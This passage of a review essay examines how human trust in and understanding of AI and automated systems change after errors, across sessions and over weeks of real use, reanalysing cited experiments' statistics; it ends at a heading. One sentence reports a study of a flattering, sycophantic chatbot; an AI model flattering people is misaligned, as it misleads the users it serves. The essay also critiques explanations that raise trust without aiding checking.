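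Scepticism helped in this experiment because half the main rules depended on things the software did badly, so the result doesn't show that users should always meet a system's weaknesses first. If a system is right 95% of the time, users who start out suspicious may reject a lot of good advice before they change their minds. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, guided training that concentrates on the system's strengths but includes occasional errors, with an explanation of why they happen.

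### When explanations soften the loss

When a system gives a wrong answer, an explanation can change whether a person accepts that answer and how they treat the system afterwards. A designer would usually want people to accept fewer wrong answers. How people should treat the system afterwards depends on how good it is.

Wang and colleagues' baggage experiment provides the most detailed evidence on the first moment. It compared heatmaps of the area that had led the AI to detect an object with explanations that showed two similar objects from the AI's training images. Among the 232 people who saw explanations both before and after the errors, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were 0.30 times as high with heatmaps as with similar objects (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.56). For example, if people accepted 20% of the wrong answers with similar objects, they would accept about 7% with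 heatmaps. Final decisions on those bags were also more accurate with heatmaps.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a heatmap lets people see where the AI's attention went wrong. If it highlights an umbrella handle as a gun, the participant can look at the handle. Pictures of two real guns show what the AI classifies as a gun, but they don't help people spot this error because they look just as convincing when the bag contains no gun. Earlier studies found that similar examples did help people judge advice, but those studies drew them from several categories, so users could notice when a case resembled examples from the wrong category.

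This account can explain only part of the result. In half the groups, the AI's errors were misses, in which it overlooked a banned object. It then had nothing to highlight or compare, so both versions showed only a statement that the AI had found nothing suspicious. Being able to check a location on the image can't have helped anyone reject those errors.

Among the 121 participants who saw either no explanation or an explanation with every bag, those shown similar objects agreed with the AI more often than those shown heatmaps or no explanation. Agreement did not differ significantly between the heatmap and no-explanation groups (p = 0.496), and final decisions were about equally accurate in all three groups. The safer conclusion is that similar objects made people more compliant, including when they should not have been, rather than that heatmaps protected people from errors. Each group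 had only about 40 people, with three errors per person, so the study could have missed a modest benefit of heatmaps.

Participants' reactions also differed by type of error. Those who saw false alarms later rated the AI as more harmful and as having less integrity than those who saw misses, although missing a weapon is the more dangerous mistake. They also agreed with the AI slightly less often over the next 24 bags (p = 0.045). Wang and colleagues suggest that visual explanations made the false alarms easier to recognise as errors. But only false alarms came with visual explanations, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the error type. People may simply find an unfounded accusation more annoying than an oversight.

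People who could ask for explanations gave the AI higher trust ratings at the end than people who received one with every bag, but the two groups did not differ in their agreement with it. Wang and colleagues excluded eight of the 79 people in the on-request groups because they had not opened explanations both before and after the errors, which may have removed some of the least interested participants. The odds of asking for an explanation in the last phase were less than half those in the first. The errors may have put people off asking, but practice on 15 bags and time pressure could have had the same effect.

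*It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid* (2023) describes an experiment in which explanations seemed to encourage reliance where it was warranted. People estimated prison sentences for 20 criminal cases with advice from an AI. Half had an accurate AI and half an inaccurate one, and the explanations were either human-like or not. Accuracy had the larger effect, and people trusted the accurate AI significantly more. Human-like explanations made no general difference to trust but increased it for the accurate AI. *Understanding Trust and Reliance Development in AI Advice* (Kahr, Rooks and colleagues, 2024) reports the same pattern for reliance, along with a replication that gave comparable results.

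Participants therefore did not accept bad advice just because it came with a human-sounding reason. This is encouraging, but it concerns the difference between a good system and a bad one. People at work usually have one fairly good system and need to notice when it fails. An explanation that makes them rely more on an accurate AI in general could also make them rely more on its rare mistakes. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether a human-like reason is better than none.

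Kahr and colleagues also found that trust in one case correlated with trust and reliance in later cases, and that reliance correlated with later trust. But with the accurate AI, trust increased over the 20 cases while reliance stayed about level.

After an error, an explanation may keep people from giving up on a useful system. Yang and colleagues observed that greater transparency may reduce the "cry wolf" effect, in which people start to ignore alarms after too many false ones. In exploratory analyses, *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that when people followed the AI and it did worse than they would have done alone, they trusted it less in the next case and made larger errors. The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so relying on it less hurt their accuracy.

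Whether a softer fall in trust is good depends on that last condition. Suppose an error leads a user to ignore the AI for the next ten cases, and the user alone is right 75% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, ignoring it loses 1.5 correct answers on average. If the AI is right only 60% of the time, ignoring it gains 1.5. An explanation that persuades the user to keep following the AI would do harm in the second case, yet trust questionnaire scores could look equally good in both. To distinguish the two cases, researchers need to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, both during the error and after it. The baggage experiment can't provide this, because the AI made no further errors after the third.

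### What minutes of recovery can show about weeks

The findings most likely to carry over to longer use are about the direction of effects. A failure lowers trust more than a success raises it, a good record tends to reduce the loss, and the first few cases influence how people interpret later ones. These patterns appeared in different tasks, though the participants were mostly students and online workers.

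These experiments measure the speed of recovery by counting cases, which can take much longer in real use. Six correct answers take a few minutes in a baggage task. A manager who consults a forecasting system once a week would need six weeks to see as many, and in that time might forget the error, hear about one that someone else encountered, or receive a new version of the software. Researchers also don't know whether a night's sleep between two cases affects recovery in the same way as a gap of a few seconds. To find out, they need to study errors that occur on separate days.

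The baggage experiment also had lower stakes than real screening. Participants earned $0.15 for each correct detection, and nobody blamed them for a missed knife. A security officer who lets a knife through because the AI missed it may remember that for years. Kahr's doctoral dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which also covers repeated sessions and people who have used a planning tool for several years, concludes that familiarity makes people more tolerant of errors, but that this tolerance is not always appropriate. Recovery after half an hour could be the start of well-founded tolerance or of complacency, and the two are hard to tell apart until the system fails again.

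The biggest difference may be that participants in these experiments have to keep seeing the AI's answers even if they no longer trust it, including the correct answers that rebuild their trust. At work, people can often stop looking. Suppose the two users in the simple model stop looking at the AI's advice once their trust falls below 0.4. The user who saw the error last drops to 0.49, keeps going and recovers. The user who saw it first drops to 0.35 and stops after one case. In the laboratory, this second user finished with the higher score, 0.62, but only because the user was shown five more correct answers, which they would never have looked at in the office.

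## Experiments spread over several sessions

When the same people take part on different days, researchers can leave a night's sleep between an error and the next correct answer, test what people remember after a break, and see how many return. The few such experiments on explanations cover days or weeks rather than months.

### One faulty recommendation in a week

*Trust Development and Explainability* (Zafari, de Pagter and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct test. It followed 171 people over seven days. Each day, participants studied a text about an emerging technology and took a five-question quiz on it. An assistant called PLANT recommended which passages to read. Participants could always open the full text, but following PLANT's recommendations saved time.

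The researchers had chosen the passages in advance, but participants believed that language-processing algorithms chose them. This method is called Wizard of Oz, because people behind the scenes do the work of a system that seems automatic. The researchers also prepared the personalisation by hand. A questionnaire matched each person to a supposed learning style, and PLANT then presented the passages as highlights in the text, a summary with audio, bullet points or a graphic.

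Two of the four groups received sound recommendations all week. The other two received sound recommendations on six days and a faulty one on day four, which pointed them to the wrong passages. Within each pair, one group could open a short description of how the algorithms worked. The group that had both this description and the faulty recommendation also received a notice that one of the models had malfunctioned and that the problem was now solved. A button led to more detail, including the passages PLANT should have recommended. After each quiz, everyone rated their trust from 0 to 100.

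| Average trust | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault on day 4, with explanations | 83.9 | 73.4 | 84.8 |
| Fault on day 4, without explanations | 84.7 | 75.8 | 79.7 |
| No fault, with explanations | 89.5 | 88.7 | 89.2 |
| No fault, without explanations | 86.6 | 85.2 | 85.7 |

On day four, people who had just received the faulty recommendation trusted PLANT significantly less than people who hadn't (74.4 against 86.7). Zafari and colleagues call the faulty recommendation a trust violation, an event that breaks the expectations on which trust rests. Part of the difference may be accurate reporting, because one questionnaire item asked what percentage of the time PLANT had performed exactly as instructed. After one fault in four days, the correct answer was lower than it had been the day before.

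Explanations made no significant difference on the first day (p = 0.56), or over the whole week in the groups that saw no fault (p = 0.2). By the day after the fault, the group with explanations had regained all the trust it had lost, while the group without them had regained less than half. But the gap between these two groups on day five was not significant (5.1 points, with a 95% margin of error of nearly 8 points; p = 0.19).

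Zafari and colleagues hypothesised that trust would rise more after the malfunction in the group with explanations. They report that this hypothesis was not supported, but their own figures are more favourable to it. From day four to day five, trust rose by 11.4 points in the group with explanations and 3.9 in the other, a significant difference (p < 0.05). Comparing the groups only on day five ignores the fact that trust had fallen slightly further in the group with explanations.

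Even so, the result can't be attributed to the explanation alone. The notice explaining the fault also included a statement that PLANT's developers had solved it, which might restore trust on its own. Separating the two effects would require another group that was told about the fix but given no explanation. The hypotheses also concerned only trust ratings, so the experiment doesn't show whether people with explanations were better at noticing which passages to ignore.

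### Explanations that nobody opens

Zafari and colleagues also describe a trend in which having explanations available, even unopened, made the system seem more trustworthy, but the ratings offer little support for this. In the groups without a fault, people who could open explanations gave ratings about three points higher on days three to five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison also combines people who read the explanations with people who ignored them, so it can't isolate the effect of unopened explanations.

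The claim about unopened explanations rests mainly on 18 interviews and a focus group. Several participants said they would like explanations to be available even if they never looked at them, but people can want a feature without trusting the system more because of it. The interviews were also optional and unpaid, so they probably attracted people who were already interested in how PLANT worked.

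The effect is still plausible. A company that offers to show its reasoning appears to have nothing to hide, and a user may assume that someone else has checked. Focus group members made the related point that they would take an explanation more seriously if it came from an institution they already considered reliable. In the airport baggage experiment, too, participants gave higher trust ratings when they could ask for explanations than when they received one every time.

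If explanations do raise trust even when users don't open them, that is a reason for concern. An unopened explanation gives the user no information about whether a recommendation is right, so any trust it adds applies equally to good and bad advice. A developer could also raise trust scores by adding an explanation button that hardly anyone presses.

An experiment could test whether having explanations available raises trust even when people don't open them. It would compare three groups: one without explanations, one that can press a button to see them, and one that sees them automatically. If few people in the second group press the button but the group still trusts the system more than the first group does, the availability of explanations must have raised their trust.

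### How trust carries over from one session to the next

*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* found that trust in one case predicted trust in the next, but it warns against treating this as proof that trust has inertia, since stable habits of answering would produce the same pattern. For example, someone who rates their trust at 80 on both Monday and Wednesday may have remembered Monday's good advice, or may rate everything 80.

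Researchers can get around the problem by randomly assigning people to different histories. Tolmeijer, Gadiraju and colleagues (2021), in *Second Chance for a First Impression?*, did this with a system that helped people find housing. It gave no explanations, so the experiment serves as a baseline for how accuracy alone affects trust across days. Each of the 201 participants took part in three sessions, two days apart. In each session they searched twice for the one house out of 12 that met all the requirements, such as a maximum rent and a location near a supermarket. They could look through the houses themselves or click a button to ask the system.

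In each session, the system was either always right or always wrong, and the eight groups covered every possible sequence of right and wrong sessions over three sessions. The group for whom the system was right in all three sessions trusted it more on average than any other group did. When the system was right in only one session, average trust over the three sessions was significantly higher if that session came first than if it came last (p = 0.013). When it was right in two sessions, the order made no significant difference.

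Tolmeijer and colleagues conclude that first impressions matter. However, even if first impressions had no special effect, average trust over all three sessions would be higher when a success came early rather than late. This would happen, for example, if trust started at 0.5 and each session moved it halfway to 1 after good advice or halfway to 0 after bad advice.

| Order of sessions | Trust after session 1 | After session 2 | After session 3 | Average |
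|---|---|---|---|---|
| good, bad, bad | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| bad, good, bad | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| bad, bad, good | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

Every session has the same influence when it happens, but the early success gives the highest average because some of its effect remains in the next two readings, while the late success affects only one reading. The ranking after the third session is the reverse. A better test of first impressions would compare third-session trust in groups that differed only in the first session, such as bad-good-good and good-good-good.

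The result does show that trust carried over from one day to the next, since trust that reset each day would have had the same average whatever the order of good and bad sessions. Trust also recovered across days. In the group that had a bad session followed by two good ones, it rose significantly after the second session and again after the third. Tolmeijer and colleagues had expected a bad first session to do more lasting damage, and they suggest that people may have thought the system was learning.

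On average, about 15% of people who opened a wrong suggestion submitted it, compared with 62% for right ones. Two sessions of good advice did not seem to make people careless in the third. In that final search, 18 people who had previously seen only good advice opened a wrong suggestion, and two of them submitted it. Among people whose advice had been wrong all along, one of seven did. These numbers are tiny, but the result is plausible because users could check a house against the requirements by clicking on it. Trust carried over from earlier sessions could be much more dangerous in tasks where checking takes an hour.

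With about 25 people per group, chance differences were also large. In the first search, before anyone could know how good the advice was, the share who asked for help ranged from 54% to 85% across groups. Small differences in later use are therefore weak evidence about whether the order of good and bad sessions mattered.

Kahr's dissertation, *The Dynamics of Trust and Reliance in Human-AI Interactions*, includes a longer experiment in which people planned deliveries in four sessions over two weeks while the AI's performance changed. Across the dissertation's studies, some early experiences anchored people's behaviour, so they relied on the AI too much or too little for a while after its performance changed.

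A study can also span several days without measuring carry-over. In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, participants were reminded each day that they were working with a different autonomous system from earlier days. The reminder makes each day more of a fresh start, which is useful for comparing systems but removes much of the reason for trust to build up.

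### Practice with explanations

Explanations might become more useful as people learn to read them, or less useful once people have learned what they can from them. Two small studies suggest different answers, partly because they measured different things.

*X-ToM* (Akula, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that explains itself in a dialogue. The user sees a blurred photograph and has to work out, for instance, whether a person is walking or running. The user asks where the left arm is, and the system unblurs a small area that helped it find the arm. The system estimates what the user has understood so far and chooses the next area accordingly. Afterwards the user predicts which body parts the system will detect in new, sharp photographs. Akula and colleagues call accuracy on this test "reliance", but it measures objective understanding.

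Among 120 participants, those who used the dialogue predicted the system's output better than those who saw only its answers. Heatmaps were no better than answers alone. Akula and colleagues suspected that one session was too short for people to understand the system fully, so they tested eight people after each of several sessions. The system could detect a body part directly, infer it from smaller parts, or infer it from the larger body around it. Understanding of direct detection improved significantly only after 2.5 sessions, and understanding of the two kinds of inference only after 4.5.

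If this holds up, a single-session test would underestimate how much people can learn from such explanations, especially about the more complicated processes. But a study of eight people can't establish how long the learning takes, because the point at which a gain becomes significant depends on the sample size as well as the speed of learning. With eight people, a test is likely to detect an average improvement only if it is at least slightly larger than one standard deviation of the individual changes. Eighty people improving at the same rate might have shown a significant gain after the first session.

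The experiment also had no comparison group that returned for the same sessions without explanations, so any improvement may have come from getting used to the test by repeatedly answering similar questions. With eight participants, one unusually quick or slow learner could also noticeably shift the average.

*Evaluating the Effect of Time on Trust Calibration of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Bernardo and Seva, 2023) had a larger sample, with 103 people in the analysis. On three consecutive days, participants identified the species in 25 photographs with help from an AI that explained its answers. They could accept its answer or enter their own. For each photograph, they rated how useful the explanation was, what emotions they felt and how much they trusted the AI. Bernardo and Seva then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly these ratings were linked to each other and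 to reliance on the AI.

| Link | First day | Third day | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived usefulness to trust | 2.43 | 0.68 | yes |
| Perceived usefulness to reliance | 2.27 | 1.57 | yes |
| Trust to reliance | 0.58 | 0.45 | barely (p = 0.046) |
| Emotion to trust | 1.66 | 1.81 | no |
| Emotion to reliance | 0.74 | 0.60 | no |

On the first day, people who found the explanations useful tended to trust the AI much more than people who didn't. By the third day this link was much weaker, while the link between emotion and trust had hardly changed. In interviews, participants said they first studied the explanations to learn the AI's limits and later treated them more as a quick cue. They also finished about four minutes faster on the third day.

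The evidence that emotional effects persist is stronger for trust than for reliance. The link between emotion and reliance was not significant on either the first or the third day, so the lack of significant change between them is weak evidence that an effect persisted. The third-day ratings were also running averages that included the first two days, so they would tend to hide change, and the two sets of figures in the table draw on overlapping data.

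People's opinions of the explanations came to predict their trust less well. This doesn't show that the explanations lost their effect, because all the participants saw them. People may have already learned what they needed from the explanations. Someone who learned on the first day that the AI confuses two kinds of bird can still use that knowledge on the third day, even if they don't find the explanation useful again.

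Bernardo and Seva recommend that designers of systems meant for longer use focus on the emotional side of explanations, because its effect lasts. That advice suits a company that wants people to keep trusting its product, but it could be harmful when the AI is wrong, since an explanation that makes people feel good about an answer doesn't help them check it.

### Explanations written by language models

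*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a month of discussions with a language-model chatbot teaches people to judge news for themselves. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with the chatbot, which searched the web and presented evidence for the correct answer. Finally, they judged new items alone.

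With the chatbot's help, people's accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points on average. When they then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, a significant fall. Rani and colleagues conclude that AI may help immediately but weaken people's ability to detect misinformation in the long term.

Participants also judged items alone at the start of each session, before any help that day. This score fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance (p = 0.127). It is the better test of lasting skill, because it comes after two weeks away and before the day's conversations have tired anyone out. Rani and colleagues mention short-term dependency and fatigue as possible reasons for the steeper fall at the end of sessions. All the participants used the chatbot, so we can't know how people would have done after a month of judging news without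 it. The safest reading is that the conversations did not build the skill.

The study could not measure over-reliance either, because the researchers had first removed the six items out of 55 that the AI got wrong. Participants whose first answer was wrong changed it in 81% of conversations, but this is a good result only because the chatbot was always arguing for the correct answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) included both correct and incorrect AI answers and found that explanations increased reliance on both. Links to sources and contradictions within an explanation each reduced reliance on incorrect answers. If Rani and colleagues' chatbot had sometimes been wrong, the month of sessions could have shown whether people get better at noticing such contradictions with practice.

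Experiments of this kind could be much larger. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no AI. Those with a chatbot each had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. The topic has little to do with explanations, but the design includes a group without AI, which the news study lacked.

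### Forgetting and dropout

A gap between sessions lets researchers test what people remember once the help is gone. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students returned about a week after their first session and worked without AI, whether or not they had been allowed to use it the first time. Researchers could test explanations the same way, by having people use a system with explanations and then predict its output a week later without them. Daily trust ratings don't show whether people remember how a system works, because people can forget that and still remember liking it.

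A shrinking difference between groups can also be mistaken for forgetting. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) compared an AI dialogue aimed at a misconception with a neutral AI dialogue and a textbook refutation, and followed people up after ten days and after two months. The corrective dialogue's advantage over the neutral one shrank by 15.8 points, and the paper attributes about 62% of that change to movement in the neutral group. Researchers would have missed this if they had followed only the people who received the corrective dialogue, and might have attributed the whole change to forgetting if they had looked only at the difference between the groups.

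Some participants also drop out before the last session. Zafari and colleagues ran a pilot with one session a week for seven weeks, and only 13 of 75 participants finished. They then shortened the study to seven days and based part of the payment on correct answers. Of the 255 people who began the housing experiment, 203 completed it. In Rani and colleagues' study, 28 of 105 participants dropped out, and the researchers excluded another ten who failed attention checks.

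A comparison between groups becomes unfair when participants drop out of them at different rates, and this difference can take time to appear. In *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, the share of participants who returned did not differ significantly between conditions after ten days. After two months it did, with 88% remaining in the corrective dialogue group and 80% in the neutral dialogue group.

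### Stakes and the freedom to stop

Spreading an experiment over several days does not make its consequences more serious for participants. At worst, a faulty PLANT recommendation could cost them €0.50 on each of a few quiz questions, and some interviewees were quite forgiving about it. Employees may be less forgiving when bad advice makes them miss a deadline.

Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Missing Pieces*, came closer to real stakes by giving 51 gig drivers a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers could compare the estimates with their actual pay. Some saw a single figure and others a range from pessimistic to optimistic. Ranges raised trust, although Chen and colleagues had expected them to lower it by drawing attention to possible errors. Finer-grained estimates and cautious wording made drivers more willing to rely on the tool even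 when they didn't trust it much. This is only indirect evidence about explanations, because a range shows how uncertain an estimate is but not the reasons behind it.

Most of these experiments also make it hard to stop using the AI. Bernardo and Seva's participants had to look at and rate its advice on every photograph, so they could stop only by leaving the study. Most of the 20 people missing from the analysis had left partway through. Some may have been busy and others may have disliked the AI, but we can't tell these reasons apart from a count of dropouts.

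The housing experiment let people do the task without using the system. Among those whose advice was wrong in every session, the share who asked for it fell from 54% in the first search to 29% in the last. Another 26 people, spread across the whole experiment, never asked for advice. Tolmeijer and colleagues reasonably left these 26 out of the analysis of trust because they had no experience of the system to rate, but they would be among the most important participants for a company deciding whether to buy such a system.

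## Mental models followed for weeks in workplaces and homes

People who use an AI system at work or at home usually form their beliefs about it while trying to get something else done. Nobody asks them to rate it after every case, and they may go for days without thinking about it. A few researchers have followed such people for days or weeks and compared their beliefs about a system with how it worked. Wrong beliefs often survived, and people sometimes became more confident in them.

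### A screen outside the manager's door

*How it Works* (Tullio, Dey and colleagues, 2007) reports a six-week field study in a university's human resources department, where staff often had to decide whether to knock on a manager's door. The researchers put a screen outside each of four managers' offices. Each screen used a colour scale from red to green to show how interruptible the manager was at that moment, with yellow in the middle for cases the software couldn't classify.

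During the three months before the study, a program asked each manager once an hour how interruptible they were. Software then learned which sounds and computer activity went with which answers. It correctly predicted 94% to 98% of the answers it had not learned from, depending on the manager. Tullio and colleagues switched off learning before the screens went up, to compare people's beliefs with a system that stayed the same.

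They studied the beliefs of eight people who reported to these managers and had no background in programming. Four saw only the colour. The other four also saw, throughout the study, up to three features that had contributed most to the current estimate, such as "talking detected". This is the same general kind of explanation as LIME's list of flu symptoms.

Tullio and colleagues interviewed each person five times, once before the screens went up and then about once a week. They asked what the system could sense, which inputs mattered most, and how it turned them into a colour. They also asked people to check their answers against recent experiences with the screens.

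Over the weeks, people listed fewer inputs, and a larger share of those they listed were correct. The average number of correct inputs barely changed (2.1 at the start and 2.0 at the end), so the improvement came from dropping wrong ones. Their reasons for ruling out inputs weren't always good. One person ruled out cameras as "too Big Brother", which happened to be right. Another ruled out sound because the colour hadn't changed after she talked with her manager in the office, but the system did use sound. People made some of the early mistakes in the interview before the screens went up, when they could only guess what such a system might use.

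The displayed features made no significant difference to these lists, although people did notice them. Someone might mention a newly discovered input in one interview, such as nearby wireless access points, but they nearly always left it out the following week. Talking was the exception, perhaps because staff already listened for voices before they knocked.

### The manager with the remote control

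The eight people held four different theories about how the system turned its inputs into a colour, and each person described much the same theory at every interview.

| How the person thought the colour was chosen | Saw features | Saw only the colour |
|---|---|---|
| The system applies a series of yes-or-no rules | 1 | 1 |
| The system recognises the manager's current activity and looks it up in a ranked list | 1 | 1 |
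| The system compares current activity with past levels, such as an average | 1 | 2 |
| The manager sets the colour by hand | 1 | 0 |

The theory that involved a comparison with past levels was the closest to the truth, and two of the three people who believed it had never seen the features. When a screen did something unexpected, people might add an input or an exception to their theory but kept the rest.

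One participant believed throughout the study that the manager controlled the colour from inside the office, and doubted that a computer could judge something as subtle as whether a person may be interrupted. When the screen was red but the manager was free, the participant assumed that the manager "hadn't hit the key" yet. The features shown under the colour should have raised doubts, since a manager who picks a colour has no obvious reason to report keyboard activity. The participant concluded that the features were there to justify the manager's choice and help visitors decide whether to respect it.

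A theory like this is hard to disprove by watching the screen, because a manager's forgetfulness could explain any wrong colour. The features couldn't correct it either, because only someone who already believed a computer was making the estimate would see them as evidence of how it did so.

Tullio and colleagues suggest that the features were too low-level to change anyone's theory. The features identified inputs but didn't show how the system combined them or what role the three months of hourly questions played. Tullio and colleagues also consider "cognitive lockup", in which experienced operators fit contradictory evidence into the theory they already have. But this explanation fits several participants poorly, because they said at the end that they had little confidence in their own theories.

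With four people in each group, the study could have detected only a very large benefit from the features. The two groups also worked in different buildings for different managers. The evidence that participants' theories stayed stable is better, because the pattern appeared in both groups, but the interviews may have contributed to it, since someone who has explained a theory aloud one week may want to be consistent the next. Some participants also avoided discussing the system with colleagues because they thought it would be cheating. In an ordinary office, a conversation with a colleague might have ended belief in the remote control theory.

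People also had little to gain from a better theory, because they could look through an open door or listen for voices, as they always had. They filled in 43 short surveys at the screens, most of them in the first two weeks, and reported relying on the display to decide whether to interrupt in only nine. The software couldn't detect whether the manager was in the room, so it sometimes showed an absent manager as interruptible.

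Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people about living with the Nest, a commercial home thermostat that learns from what people do. Ten of them also took part in a three-week diary study. People liked the Nest overall but found its intelligent features less useful and less intuitive than expected. They had difficulty understanding how it worked, and it couldn't infer the reasons for their actions. For example, if someone turned the heating down because the house was full of guests, the thermostat couldn't detect that this was an exception.

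Several participants developed workarounds, which may help explain why poor mental models last. A workaround gets the room to the right temperature without the user having to learn why it was wrong, so the user has less reason to revise their mental model.

### Fifteen extra minutes with a teacher

Teaching people directly gave better results. For *Tell Me More?* (2012), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built AuPair, an internet radio service that recommended music. Users started a station by naming an artist. They could then adjust it by rating a song, complaining that it was too mellow, or telling the station to prefer or avoid music that matched certain words.

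All 62 participants, only one of whom had any familiarity with computer science, had a 15-minute lesson on how to use the service. The same researcher taught everyone from a script, with slides, demonstrations and practice. Thirty of them then had another 15 minutes on how the software chose songs. For example, everyone learned that a station plays music by similar artists, but only these thirty learned that the software judges similarity from the words used to describe artists and gives more weight to distinctive words. Someone who knows this can work out that "Merseybeat" will steer a station better than "oldies".

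Participants then used the service on their own and returned on the fifth day. Kulesza and colleagues had asked them to listen for at least two hours in total. On the first and last days, participants answered the same six multiple-choice questions, each asking which of four actions would best achieve a goal, such as hearing more artists similar to the Beatles. Each answer counted as +1 if right and −1 if wrong, multiplied by a confidence score from 1 to 4 that depended on how many options the participant could rule out. The total, which Kulesza and colleagues call the soundness of the mental model, ranges from −24 to +24. A participant with four right answers and two wrong ones would score 8 with the highest confidence on every question and 2 with the lowest.

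People who had the longer lesson scored higher straight after it (p = 0.004) and again on the fifth day (p < 0.001). Leaving confidence out of the scoring barely changed these differences. Neither group's average changed significantly between the two tests, so people kept what they had learned for at least five days and learned little more from using the service. However, the test favoured the longer lesson. Kulesza and colleagues had designed that lesson by describing how the software would respond to each action a user could take, and the questions covered the same material.

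By the fifth day, people with the short lesson were about as sure of how the system worked as people with the longer one, although they still understood it less well. Their certainty ratings had risen from 4.5 out of 7 on the first day to 5.25, while the other group's had fallen from 5.6 to 5.3.

### Understanding and control

Kulesza and colleagues also examined whether a better mental model gives people more control over the system, but their evidence for this is weaker. Neither the longer lesson (p = 0.129) nor a high score on the last day (p = 0.272) predicted how satisfied people were with their playlists. People whose scores rose most between the two tests were more likely to think that adjusting the station had been worth the effort (p = 0.041), but the improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in their answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly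 missed significance (p = 0.053).

Among people who had the longer lesson, those who improved more also made more adjustments (r = 0.39), but the others showed no such correlation (r = 0.01). Kulesza and colleagues take this as evidence that understanding led to better adjustments, because if adjusting a station taught people how it worked, both groups should have learned from it. However, with about 30 people in each group, a gap this large between two correlations could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.13). The longer lesson may also have helped people learn from their adjustments, in which case both explanations would be partly right.

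Participants also filled in a questionnaire about their confidence in using unfamiliar software. Confidence rose for 22 of the 30 people who had the longer lesson and for 16 of the other 32. The paper reports that 22 of 30 is significantly better than an even split. Comparing the two groups directly is the fairer test of the lesson, and it gives a p-value of about 0.06.

Even a modest gain in control would justify 15 minutes of teaching, and the extra detail doesn't seem to have put people off. People who had the longer lesson found the service no more mentally demanding than those who had the short one. They tended to criticise it with words like "simplistic" and "annoying", while people who had the short lesson chose "confusing" and "overwhelming".

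### A robot on the ward

The most detailed study of how people's understanding of a system changes at work is *Dynamics of Mental Models* (Gebellí, Garell and colleagues, 2025), which followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants for five weeks in a rehabilitation unit for elderly patients. A robot patrolled the patients' rooms day and night. If it detected someone lying on the floor, a patient standing alone, or a closed door that should have been open, it sent an alert and a picture to the staff's phones. One of them then pressed a button to take charge of the alert and went to the room.

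Staff also received alerts when the robot itself was in trouble, such as when it was lost or its path was blocked. Alerts could include an optional "explain me more" button. One explanation was that the robot had assumed a door was closed because it found no available path into the room. Gebellí and colleagues made explanations optional partly to avoid overwhelming busy staff and partly to know who had asked for one.

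The robot was in nearly continuous use and entered rooms 7,656 times. The researchers had spent seven months designing its job with the staff, so the results are unlikely to reflect a robot that was useless and ignored.

Staff filled in a questionnaire before and after a hands-on tutorial and then once a week, which gave 105 responses in total. Each questionnaire had six multiple-choice questions about the robot, each with five options. The share of correct answers measured objective understanding. After each answer, people rated how sure they were from 1 to 7, and the average, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, measured subjective understanding. The two scales aren't directly comparable, since a middle rating doesn't mean that someone expects to get half the questions right, but it is informative if one score rises and the other doesn't.

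### What staff had a chance to learn

Gebellí and colleagues classed a question as learnable for a particular person only if that person had had access to the answer. There were three ways to get it:

- The tutorial covered two questions about the button for taking charge of an alert.
- People could learn the answers to two more by working alongside the robot. These asked what it does after finding a closed door, and what staff should do when something is in its way.
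- The last two asked how the robot detects a standing person and how it detects a closed door. They counted as learnable only for people who had opened a related explanation.

The same question could therefore be learnable for one nurse and unlearnable for another. This idea is useful because it distinguishes people who failed to learn something from people who never had the chance.

| | Before the tutorial | After the tutorial | Correlation with hours of use |
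|---|---|---|---|
| Learnable: subjective understanding | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Learnable: objective understanding | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Unlearnable: subjective understanding | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Unlearnable: objective understanding | 0.24 | 0.30 (not significant) | −0.40 |

In the tutorial columns, "learnable" covers only the two questions the tutorial answered. In the last column, it also includes whatever people could have learned by working with the robot or opening explanations.

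The tutorial improved people's answers to the two questions it covered. It also made them much surer of their answers to the other four, which did not improve significantly. This is the best evidence in the study that people can feel they understand more without understanding more, because it compares the same 19 people shortly before and after the tutorial. The evidence of real learning is narrow, because the two questions the tutorial covered are almost identical as published, and both are about what happens when someone presses the button.

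In the following weeks, staff with more hours of use were surer of their answers to unlearnable questions (r = 0.30) but got fewer of them right (r = −0.40). Gebellí and colleagues had expected objective understanding to stay level on these questions, not to fall. They suggest that the robot worked in counterintuitive ways and that nothing corrected the staff's guesses. For example, a nurse who has watched the robot stop in front of several closed doors might well come to believe that it recognises a closed door as a flat vertical surface, which was one of the wrong options.

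People's accounts of where they got their answers fit this pattern. Before the tutorial, most said they were guessing. Over the weeks, they increasingly credited their experience with the robot, but many who were moderately sure of an answer still called it a guess. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that becoming comfortable with a machine makes people feel that they understand it in general, including parts they have only imagined. They expect trust to depend more on subjective understanding, and performance more on objective understanding. If they are right, staff could come to trust a robot more each week without getting any better at working with it.

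### How far to believe the fall

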